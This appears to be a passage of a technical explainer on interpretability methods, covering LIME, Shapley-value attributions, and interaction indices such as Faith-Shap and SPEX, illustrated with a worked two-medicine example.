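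The range also depends on which models the set can include. In one task in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), a search across several types of model found one that predicted perfectly, so the importance scores didn't vary. A set of only decision trees for the same task included some that predicted worse than a constant guess. Some of the variables in those trees had negative importance, which means that shuffling those variables reduced the error.

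*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) instead recommends combining several models into one before measuring importance. This can reduce the error that comes from relying on one imperfect model, but a single score for the combined model does not show how widely good models differ. A set of models built from the recorded variables also cannot show how important an unrecorded variable would have been. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) therefore extends the use of such sets to cases where a common cause of a variable and the outcome is missing from the data.

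## How is a single prediction divided among its variables?

An importance score covers many cases. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one patient a score of 60 needs a local explanation, which usually assigns each variable a number, called an attribution, for its share of that prediction. In an additive model, this share is the variable's own contribution. When variables interact, part of the prediction depends on several of them together, and a method that reports one number per variable has to choose how to divide that part among them.

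### Fitting a linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME imitates a complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of its parts switched off. In a text, this means deleting words, and in an image, greying out patches.
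2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few variables to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the attributions.

One test of LIME used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier correctly sorted 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

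For a patient on both medicines, LIME could create copies of the patient with either or both medicines removed. The model's score is 60 for the original patient, 70 for the copy on X alone, 60 for the copy on Y alone and 50 for the untreated copy. No linear model fits all four scores, so the attributions depend on how quickly LIME's weights fall as copies differ more from the original patient.

| Loss of weight for each medicine switched off | X | Y |
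|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | 0 |
| Half | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Nine tenths | +1.8 | −8.2 |

As the neighbourhood narrows further, the attributions approach 0 and −10, the effects of X and Y on a patient who already takes the other medicine. The linear model's output can also differ from the prediction, as in the middle row, where it is 62.2 for this patient instead of 60.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies also adds uncertainty when there are many variables.

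### Sharing a payoff among players

Shapley's rule, which can divide a model's variance or accuracy among its variables, can also divide one prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players earn something together. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S can earn without the others. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that they add when the players join one at a time in a random order. With p players, the value for player i is

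φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other players, and |S| is the size of S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before player i. With three players, for example, player i joins first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and second, after one particular player, with probability 1/6.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

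- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why the dummy, symmetry, efficiency and additivity axioms allow only one way to divide a game's value among its players. Any game is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value (possibly negative) when every member of a certain group is present and zero otherwise. Players outside the group add nothing, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require equal shares. Additivity then requires each player's total to be the sum of their shares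 in the simple games.

### From a model to a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to predictions in a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The variables are the players, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the variables in S are known. This is the average prediction over all cases when no variables are known and the actual prediction when all of them are known, and the attributions divide the difference between these two predictions among the variables.

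Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number for each variable. They proved that, for a given v, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The explanation must add up to the prediction, an absent variable must get zero, and a variable's number must not fall if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much to every group as before. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three conditions.

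Their theorem specifies how to divide v, but not how to calculate v. Most models need a value for every variable, so they cannot make a prediction from X alone. Someone has to supply values for the absent variables, usually from a set of reference cases called the background data.

Suppose we explain the score of the patient on both medicines, using all four combinations as background data. The average score across the four is 60. Fixing X at "yes" and taking Y from the background gives an average of 65. Fixing only Y at "yes" gives 60, as does fixing both. X therefore adds 5 points if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, an average of +2.5. Y adds nothing if it is fixed first and subtracts 5 if it is fixed second, an average of −2.5.

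Now suppose the background is a single untreated patient. With nothing known, the score is 50. X adds 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it receives +10. Y adds 10 if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes second, so it receives 0.

The results are related, because attributions with several background cases are the average of the attributions with each case as the only reference.

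| Reference case | Its score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither medicine | 50 | +10 | 0 |
| X alone | 70 | 0 | −10 |
| Y alone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both medicines | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four | 60 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

With the untreated reference, the attributions explain why this patient scores 10 points more than someone on no medicine, and all 10 points are attributed to X. The full background instead compares the patient with the average, which equals the patient's score, so the attributions cancel. Y's attribution of −2.5 comes entirely from the comparison with patients on X alone, who score 70.

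A clinic that gives X to everyone might use only patients on X as background data. X would then receive 0 and Y would receive −5. Y receives the full −10 only in a comparison with a patient on X alone. That matches the 10 points that the patient whose prediction is being explained would gain by stopping Y.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) objected that people justify Shapley values by their uniqueness, although different ways of filling in values for absent variables give very different results. They proposed taking those values from a single reference case, and proved a uniqueness theorem for that version. Someone still has to choose the reference case, but the comparison with it is easy to state.

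### What happens to the interactions

Every Shapley value contains parts of the variable's interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write it as

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/p) f₁…ₚ

where fᵢ is the variable's main effect and the sums cover its interactions with one other variable, with two others, and so on. Each interaction is divided equally among its members. These are the equal shares in Shapley's proof, because each interaction acts as a simple game that only its full group of variables can win.

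The choice of background determines how the prediction is split into main effects and an interaction. Using all four cases as the background gives the functional ANOVA decomposition. For the patient on both medicines, the main effects are +5 for X and 0 for Y, and the interaction is −5. Each medicine is assigned half of the interaction, so the result is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for X and 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 for Y. With the untreated reference as the background, the main effects are 20 for X and 10 for Y, and the interaction is −20, so the result is 20 − 10 = 10 for X and 10 − 10 = 0 for Y.

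A zero attribution therefore doesn't mean that a variable is irrelevant to a prediction. With the untreated reference, Y gets zero because its own effect and its half of the interaction cancel. A large interaction can also produce small attributions when it is divided among many variables. An example is the model of five yes-or-no variables whose output is 1 if the number of yeses is even and 0 if it is odd. With all combinations as background data, a case with an output of 1 is 0.5 above average, so each variable gets 0.1, even though changing any one of them would lower the output by 1.

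Different models can also have the same attributions, so a reader who sees only the attributions cannot tell which model produced them. Suppose the medicines did not interact, and X added 5 points to a score of 60 while Y subtracted 5. A patient on both would score 60, with attributions of +2.5 for X and −2.5 for Y, as before. But in this model, stopping Y would raise the score by 5 and stopping X would lower it by 5. In the original model, stopping Y raises it by 10 and stopping X changes nothing.

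Looking at several cases helps. These are the attributions for every type of patient in the original model, with all four cases as background data:

| Patient | Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither medicine | 50 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| X alone | 70 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Y alone | 60 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Both medicines | 60 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Taking Y counts for +2.5 in one patient and −2.5 in another, which could not happen in an additive model. People often plot a variable's attributions against its values for many cases, and vertical spread among cases with the same value is a sign of interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that an additive model produces no such spread if absent variables are replaced independently of the known ones. They trained a generalized additive model on travel data and found that the attributions for one variable lay almost exactly on the model's curve for it. Spread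 doesn't show which other variables are responsible, but interaction indices, which assign numbers to groups of variables, can help identify them.

The equal split is a convention. Shapley's rule treats each variable as either present or absent, so it ignores how much each one matters at the values in between. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves all variables together from their reference values to their actual values in small steps and adds up each variable's effect. Suppose the function is x₁² · x₂ and both variables go from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 unless both change, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients assigns ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂. Both divisions add up to 1, and nothing in the function makes either one the correct division.

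### Replacing absent variables when variables are correlated

When variables are correlated, there are two main ways to supply the absent values. The interventional version draws them from the background data without regard to the known values, as the calculations above did. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known values, so if a patient is known to be 80, it uses only the driving experience, income and health of other 80-year-olds. The two versions give the same results when the variables are independent.

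Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but estimated it by assuming independence, which gives the interventional version. Other researchers then tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was a mistake because the interventional version is the right quantity.

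Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where both are 0 or 1 and always equal. The average output is ½. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average, and the interventional version gives all of that difference to x₁. The conditional version gives ¼ to each, because learning that x₂ is 1 also reveals x₁. Janzing and colleagues consider an algorithm's inputs to be causes of its output, separate from the real-world facts they describe. An analyst can change one input and leave the rest alone, even if the corresponding facts always go together. Explaining the algorithm therefore requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

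Like Shapley effects, the conditional version can credit variables that a model doesn't use, which could mislead an auditor who asks whether an insurer's model uses age. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from data on 442 patients. The model used only three of ten variables, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

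Conditioning on exact matches in the data can also give every variable the same attribution. If every measurement of a patient is unique, learning any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever variable comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives each variable an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave body mass index and sex identical attributions. Counting near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

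The argument for conditioning is that the interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as an 80-year-old who has just learned to drive. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Suppose a model adds 10 times one temperature reading and subtracts 10 times another, and the two readings are always nearly identical. On a day 3 degrees warmer than average, the interventional attributions are +30 and −30, even though the two terms nearly cancel in any real prediction. The conditional attributions are close to zero.

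Aas and colleagues developed more accurate ways to estimate the conditional version. They also propose giving a single attribution to a group of dependent variables, which for the temperature readings would avoid numbers that cancel each other out.

The equivalent models of the two medicines, one using X and Y and the other using X and Z (whether the patient takes exactly one medicine), show how far apart the versions can be. For a patient on both medicines, with all four types of patient as background data, the attributions are:

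| Version | Model | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Uses X and Y | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Interventional | Uses X and Z | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Conditional | Either | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The interventional version correctly gives zero to the variable that each model ignores. The conditional version gives the same explanation for each model, because it depends only on predictions for real cases. For the model that uses X and Y, it gives zero to Y and credits Z, which the model never uses. But someone who wants to learn about the medicines rather than a formula might not want the explanation to change when an equivalent model replaces the original.

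Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the variables by attribution and set them to their average values one by one, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because the log-odds in their model were linear, and in a linear model a variable's interventional attribution is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The test confirms that the interventional version describes the model, but not that a real applicant could change one variable alone.

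The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first model was of a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did, because it gave credit to genes that the model had passed over. With a model that instead spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional ranking gave credit to those genes as well. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

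Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most uses, since the aim is usually to explain a particular model. That seems right for an auditor checking whether a model uses age. But they note that if a model without age is using other variables as a substitute for it, the conditional version can reveal this, while the interventional version would not.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which requires knowing how the variables affect one another in the world. Setting one variable also changes the variables it causes. If people gain driving experience as they get older, age can receive credit for affecting a prediction through experience, even if the model does not use age directly. Experience gets no credit for affecting the prediction through age, because gaining experience does not change a person's age. The explanations are reliable only if the causal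 assumptions are correct.

### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs v for every group of variables, and the number of groups doubles with each added variable. For each group, the model may have to run on hundreds of background cases. Sarpong and Commey consider an exact calculation generally infeasible with more than about twenty variables.

The simplest shortcut is to draw some orders at random and average over those alone. The estimate is right on average, but its typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, but gives a copy with s of the p variables known a weight of

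(p − 1) / [ C(p, s) · s · (p − s) ]

where C(p, s) is the number of groups of size s. With ten variables, a copy has a weight of 0.1 if one variable is absent and about 0.0014 if five are. The weight is again 0.1 if nine are absent. In LIME, by contrast, a copy's weight keeps falling as it becomes less like the original. This is why SHAP is not a description of the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a case, although it explains one prediction at a time. Bordt and von Luxburg emphasise this difference, which they say runs contrary to popular belief.

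For collections of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes the values without random sampling. Each route through a tree tests only a few variables, so the algorithm can go through the tree once, tracking how all the possible groups would affect each route. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 end points each and a depth of five, this comes to 400,000 steps, while listing every possible group would take about a quadrillion steps with 50 variables.

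TreeSHAP can compute the interventional version or estimate a conditional version. For the conditional version, it follows both branches whenever a tree tests an absent variable and weights each by its share of the training cases. The two versions can produce different values for correlated variables, so "exact" here means only "without sampling error".

Researchers are still finding faster methods for other models. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) first train a substitute that imitates the model but has a convenient mathematical structure. The number of runs of the substitute needed to explain one variable grows in proportion to the number of variables. With 20 variables, computing all the attributions takes 800 runs, whereas listing every group would require more than a million values of v.

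In the paper's tests, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than a sampling method that also computes interactions, at similar accuracy. But the attributions are exact only for the substitute model, so a user has to check how closely it imitates the original. If the substitute's value for every group of variables is within some margin of the original's, no Shapley value can be wrong by more than twice that margin.

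### Models that give false explanations

LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, so a dishonest company can exploit them in the same way as partial dependence plots. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a model's predictions for real people can be discriminatory while its LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations look harmless.

The usual defence against this kind of deception is to use only plausible artificial cases, for example by training a second model to fill in the absent values. This makes the cases harder for the dishonest model to distinguish from real ones, but someone has to check that the second model produces realistic cases. It also moves the explanation towards the conditional version, which can give credit to variables that the model being explained does not use. An auditor looking for discrimination is therefore better protected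 against deception but less certain about which variables the model uses.

### What a report of attributions should include

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, which found a median correlation below 0.5 between the methods' rankings of the variables. They argue that we can learn little about a model from such disagreement unless the methods share the same assumptions. Their survey classifies methods by five choices: how to treat absent variables, what reference to compare the case with, which path to follow from the reference to the case, how to alter the case, and how to pass credit back through the layers of a neural network. Shapley values depend mainly on the first two choices, and LIME depends mainly on how it alters the case.

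They propose that every study using attributions should report ten things:

1. the model and the exact output it explains, such as a probability or its log-odds
2. what counts as a variable, and any grouping or rescaling for display
3. the reference case or background data
4. the treatment of absent variables
5. the path or the method of sampling groups
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples and the uncertainty in the results
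8. whether the attributions change when the model's learned values are replaced with random ones, or when it is trained on scrambled outcomes
9. a measure of how well the attributions match the model's behaviour, and one of how stable they are
10. the known weaknesses that apply

One example report describes a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 variables. It specifies the interventional version of TreeSHAP with 1,000 background cases and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

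Following the proposed checklist would resolve most of the ambiguities in the example of the two medicines. A reader who knew the background data would understand why X has an attribution of 10 in one report and 2.5 in another. However, none of the ten items covers how much of a prediction comes from interactions. A report could include all ten and still not show that Y's attribution of −2.5 is half of an interaction and that its main effect is zero.

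## How are the interactions themselves measured?

An attribution mixes a variable's own effect with its share of every interaction. Separating the two requires measuring the interactions directly. The H-statistic measures them for a whole model, while interaction indices measure them for one prediction by giving a number to each group of variables.

### The H-statistic

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic in 2008. It compares the partial dependence surface for two variables with the separate curve for each. If the variables do not interact, adding the two curves gives the surface. H² is the share of the surface's variation that the sum of the curves misses:

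H² = Σ [PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) − PD₁(x₁) − PD₂(x₂)]² / Σ PD₁₂(x₁, x₂)²

The sums run over the cases in the data, after shifting each PD function so that it averages zero.

The model of the two medicines has no other variables, so its surface is the four scores. Measured from their average of 60, the scores are −10 for neither medicine, +10 for X alone, 0 for Y alone and 0 for both. Their squares add up to 200. Subtracting the curve for X (−5 without it, +5 with it) and the flat curve for Y leaves, in the same order, −5, +5, +5 and −5, whose squares add up to 100. H² is therefore 100/200, or 0.5, which is also the interaction's share of the variance in the functional ANOVA decomposition.

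H² measures an interaction relative to the two variables' total effect. If the main effect of X were ten times as large, H² would fall to about 0.01, although the medicines would interfere with each other exactly as before. If neither medicine had a main effect and the interaction moved each score by only 0.1 points, H² would be 1. H² is therefore unstable when both main effects are weak, because the denominator is then tiny and a small chance variation in training or sampling can produce a high value. As a result, a ranking of pairs by H² may start with two variables that the model hardly uses.

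Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested H² on models trained on artificial data with eight variables and known interactions. The top-ranked pairs were all correct for random forests, but only 54% were correct for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. Interaction indices, averaged over cases, ranked the correct pairs first every time. Weak main effects are a plausible cause of H²'s errors, though Oh did not test this. Most of the functions that generated the data left out several of the eight variables, and flexible models often learn weak, accidental effects for such variables.

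Correlated variables are also a problem, because H² is calculated from partial dependence, which includes predictions for impossible cases. A model's arbitrary predictions for 80-year-olds who have just learned to drive could look like an interaction between age and driving experience. Even without impossible cases, H² changes with how often each combination occurs. Suppose doctors usually prescribe the two medicines together, so that 40% of patients take both, 40% take neither, and 10% take each one alone. With the same four scores, H² falls from 0.5 to 0.39.

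### Splitting the output when variables are correlated

The functional ANOVA decomposition changes for the same reason, and its simple recipe no longer works. Giles Hooker proposed a version for correlated variables in 2007. It weights each combination by how often it occurs and is hierarchically orthogonal, like the generalized decomposition by Ferrere and colleagues. For the patients who usually get both medicines or neither, it gives these parts:

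| Case | Share of patients | Constant | Main effect of X | Main effect of Y | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 57 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 50 |
| X alone | 10% | 57 | +5 | 0 | +8 | 70 |
| Y alone | 10% | 57 | −5 | 0 | +8 | 60 |
| Both | 40% | 57 | +5 | 0 | −2 | 60 |

A patient on both medicines now has an interaction of −2 instead of −5, although the medicines work as before. The interaction has to average zero over the patients, and most patients are now in the two groups where it is negative.

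In this example, the variances of the parts still add up to the total (25 + 16 = 41), but only because Y has no main effect. If both medicines had main effects, those effects would be correlated, and part of the variance could not be assigned to either medicine alone. If every patient took both or neither, X and Y would be identical in the data, and any division of the main effect between them would fit equally well. If almost every patient did, small changes in the data could change the division a lot.

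Shapley methods also split a model into main effects and interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, under a mild condition, each way of treating absent variables corresponds to exactly one such split. When variables are correlated, the conditional version can produce an interaction that the model does not contain. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model returns x₁ and does not use x₂, which is identical to x₁. For a case where both are 1, the expected output is ½ when neither variable is known and 1 once either is known. Each variable therefore gets a main effect of +½, and an interaction of −½ is needed to bring the total back to 1. The interventional version correctly gives no interaction, because it changes x₂ without changing x₁.

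### The difference of differences

Interaction indices use the same v(S) as Shapley values, the average prediction when only the variables in S are known. For variables i and j, and a group T of other known variables, the difference of differences is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The interaction between variables i and j is how much knowing j changes the effect of i, and it is zero when the two do not interact. For the patient on both medicines, it is 60 − 65 − 60 + 60 = −5 with all four types of patient as background data, and 60 − 70 − 60 + 50 = −20 against a single untreated patient. Compared with no treatment, the two medicines together give 20 points less benefit than the sum of their separate benefits. The interaction is closer to zero with all four types as background because their average already includes some of that loss.

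With more than two variables, the result can depend on which others are already known. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! · (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] · δᵢⱼ(T)

The sum covers every group T of the other variables. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of T join before i and j, if i and j join as a single player.

To see how the index works with three variables, suppose that the medicines interfere only in patients under seventy, so that an older patient on both scores 80:

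score = 50 + 20·X + 10·Y − 20·X·Y·A

Here A is 1 for patients under seventy. We compare a younger patient on both medicines, who scores 60, with an untreated older patient, who scores 50. If age is unknown, the model uses the older patient's age and the medicines do not interact. If age is known, the difference of differences is −20. The index for X and Y averages 0 and −20, which gives −10. The other two pairs, X with age and Y with age, also get −10, because the effect needs all three variables and so contributes equally to each pair.

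The index is also the change in X's Shapley value between Y always being absent and Y always being present. Here, X's Shapley value falls from 20 to 10.

### What each index preserves

The ordinary Shapley values in this example are 13.3 for X, 3.3 for Y and −6.7 for age, which add up to the 10 points that need explaining. Adding the three pair indices of −10 gives −20, so the interaction indices can't simply join the list. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that this can exaggerate interactions or give them signs that seem wrong. Several later methods change the numbers so that the total is right:

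| Method | X | Y | Age | Each of the three pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 13.3 | 3.3 | −6.7 | −10 | −20 |
| SHAP interaction values | 23.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 | −10 | 10 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 20 | 10 | 0 | −6.7 | 10 |
| Faith-Shap | 23.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 | −10 | 10 |

SHAP interaction values keep the Shapley interaction index for each pair and adjust the numbers for single variables, so that a variable's number plus half of each of its interactions equals its ordinary Shapley value. For X, adding half of each of its two interactions to 23.3 gives 13.3 again. But the three-way interaction now affects the numbers for single variables. Age gets +3.3, although changing only the untreated patient's age would not change the score. The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg extend this method from pairs to groups of up to n variables.

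The Shapley-Taylor index keeps lower-order effects separate from higher-order interactions. Its values of 20, 10 and 0 are the changes in the model's output when one variable changes and the others stay at their reference values. Interactions among more variables than the chosen order are assigned to the largest groups allowed, so the three pairs share the −20 equally. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that only their index satisfies the usual Shapley axioms together with a rule against assigning a higher-order interaction to groups below the top order. They named it after the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its derivatives at one point. The drawback is that every value below the top order depends on how the model behaves near the reference case.

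Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed Faith-Shap in 2023. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes it as choosing the numbers whose sums come closest to v(S) over all groups, using weights that come from Shapley's axioms. In the example, Faith-Shap's predictions are 3.3 points too high when one variable is known and 3.3 too low when two are. The Shapley-Taylor index is exact when one variable is known but 6.7 points too low when two are, so its total squared error is twice as large.

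Faith-Shap and SHAP interaction values agree here only because the example is small. If a model consisted of a single four-way interaction, SHAP interaction values would assign each pair a third of it, Faith-Shap three tenths, and Shapley-Taylor a sixth. Anyone who reports a pairwise interaction therefore needs to name the index used, especially if the model may contain higher-order interactions.

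### When the indices agree

These measures agree when the order of the explanation is high enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of effects that each involve at most n variables, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all return the same numbers. Those numbers are the model's terms in the decomposition that matches how absent variables are treated. The proof covers the interventional version even when variables are correlated, but the conditional version only when they are independent.

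Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they describe an additive model exactly. In the example with age, all three methods at order three return 20 for X, 10 for Y, −20 for the three-way interaction, and zero for everything else. Someone who does not know the highest order of interaction in a model can raise n one step at a time. Once n reaches that order, the explanation stops changing.

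Bordt and von Luxburg used the full decomposition to compare several kinds of model on small datasets. They calculated the average order of each model's effects, weighted by size. In the example of the two medicines, this average is 1.5 if we leave out the constant. Models with higher-order interactions were not always more accurate. The clearest case was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar cases in the training data. It had very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. Its predictions are still easy to explain by showing those similar cases, so a high order does not make every kind of explanation difficult.

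High-order effects are also hard to estimate, since each v(S) is an average over a sample of background cases. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with ten-variable checkerboard functions, each with only one interaction. With small samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that did not exist. For an interaction of order three, these false effects disappeared with enough samples. For order seven, the estimates reliably showed that a high-order interaction was present, but estimates of its size were still imprecise with samples of up to a million.

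### Why a signed number is not enough

Even a perfectly measured interaction doesn't show how the variables affect each other. Oh gives an example with two variables that are each high or low with equal chance. In one model, the output is 1 if either variable is high, so either can replace the other. When both are high, the pair's interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. In another model, the output is 1 only if both are high, so a low variable prevents a high one from having any effect. When only the first is high, the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 again.

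To tell such cases apart, Oh compares the case being explained with many background cases and calculates three averages for each variable:

- A, the standalone effect: the change when a background case receives this variable's value from the explained case.
- B, the effect in context: the change when the explained case gets back its own value of this variable, after having a background case's value.
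- C, the effect of the rest: the change when a background case receives all the other values from the explained case.

The interaction D is B − A. Each variable then gets the first label in this list whose condition it meets:

1. **Inactive:** A and B are both too small to matter.
2. **Standalone:** D is too small to matter, either absolutely or compared with A and B.
3. **Reversed:** A and B both matter but have opposite signs.
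4. **Amplified:** B is larger than A, ignoring signs.
5. **Redundant:** C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D, so the other variables replace at least half of the lost effect.
6. **Gated:** none of the above, so the context weakens the effect without replacing it.

By default, an effect has to exceed a tenth of the output's standard deviation to matter. Oh also repeats the labelling on 300 random resamples of the background cases and reports how often the most common label appears.

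For the patient on both medicines, the rules give these results:

| Background | Medicine | A | B | C | D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patient | X | +20 | 0 | +10 | −20 | Redundant |
| Untreated patient | Y | +10 | −10 | +20 | −20 | Reversed |
| All four types | X | +5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | Gated |
| All four types | Y | 0 | −5 | +5 | −5 | Amplified |

"Reversed" describes Y well, since Y helps an untreated patient and harms one on X. With all four types as background, the label changes to "amplified", because the standalone effects of Y on different patients cancel out. The label for X changes as well, and with the untreated background X only just meets the condition for "redundant". The labels add information to the number −20 or −5, but they depend on the background data as much as the numbers do.

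Oh tested the labels on models trained to imitate functions whose logic was known. The labels were correct in 86% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of model. Accuracy was almost perfect for amplified and reversed effects but only 76% for gated effects and 74% for redundant ones. Labels based only on the size and sign of the interaction values never distinguished redundant from gated effects. Oh's rules worked about as well with Shapley interaction values as with the new method, when the summed attributions of the other variables were used in place of C. The useful part is therefore the set of rules, which users can apply to other indices.

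Oh found that, among variables with a clear, active label in four real datasets, about half of the pairs of nearly identical attributions had different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, the interaction part of smoking averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body mass index of at least 30 and −$8,804 for other smokers. Smoking raised the predicted charge for both groups, but the rest of the profile amplified the effect in the first and weakened it in the second.

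The labels also depend on the threshold above which an effect counts as important. In a separate test, labels on trained models matched those on the true function in 95% of cases at the default threshold, but only 60% to 70% when the threshold was ten times lower. The method took 1.4 to 15 times as long as a standard way of estimating Shapley values. It also treats all the other variables as one group, so a label such as "gated" does not show which of them is responsible. Identifying that variable requires a separate calculation for pairs, which was slightly less accurate than existing indices. Oh has not yet tested whether the labels help people.

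### Finding a few interactions among hundreds of inputs

The calculations so far involve few variables. Computing an exact index, like computing exact Shapley values, can require v for every group of variables, and 100 variables form more than 10³⁰ groups. A language model's input may contain hundreds of words, and the model's response often depends on combinations of them. Interaction methods for such models therefore have to find the important groups without checking them all.

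*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs. It masks some of the words in a text and records how the model's output changes. It then uses a Fourier transform to describe the output as a sum of effects. Each effect is a multiple of the even-or-odd pattern that interactions between yes-or-no variables have in functional ANOVA. For the two medicines, with all four combinations equally common, the transform gives the same parts as functional ANOVA.

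SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the possible effects are large. The search has four steps:

1. Choose sets of masked texts such that the many possible effects collapse into a much smaller number of sums. If few effects are large, many of these sums contain only one large effect.
2. Repeat the measurements with certain masks switched. Each switch either reverses the sign of an effect or leaves it alone, depending on which words the effect involves.
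3. Read the pattern of signs as a code that identifies the words. Because small effects add noise, SPEX uses an error-correcting code of the kind that recovers damaged messages.
4. Subtract the effects found so far, which may leave only one large effect in some of the other sums, and search again.

With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five inputs. There are about 79 million possible groups of five or fewer inputs.

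In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", ordinary attributions treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive, while SPEX finds that they are positive as a pair. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was moving away from the people on the track. SPEX found that a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had fitted the familiar version of the puzzle too closely.

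The SPEX paper measured accuracy by using the effects it found to predict the model's output for 10,000 new versions of each text, with words masked at random. On long texts, SPEX predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single number. On short texts, it was about as accurate as indices that check every group of words up to a certain size.

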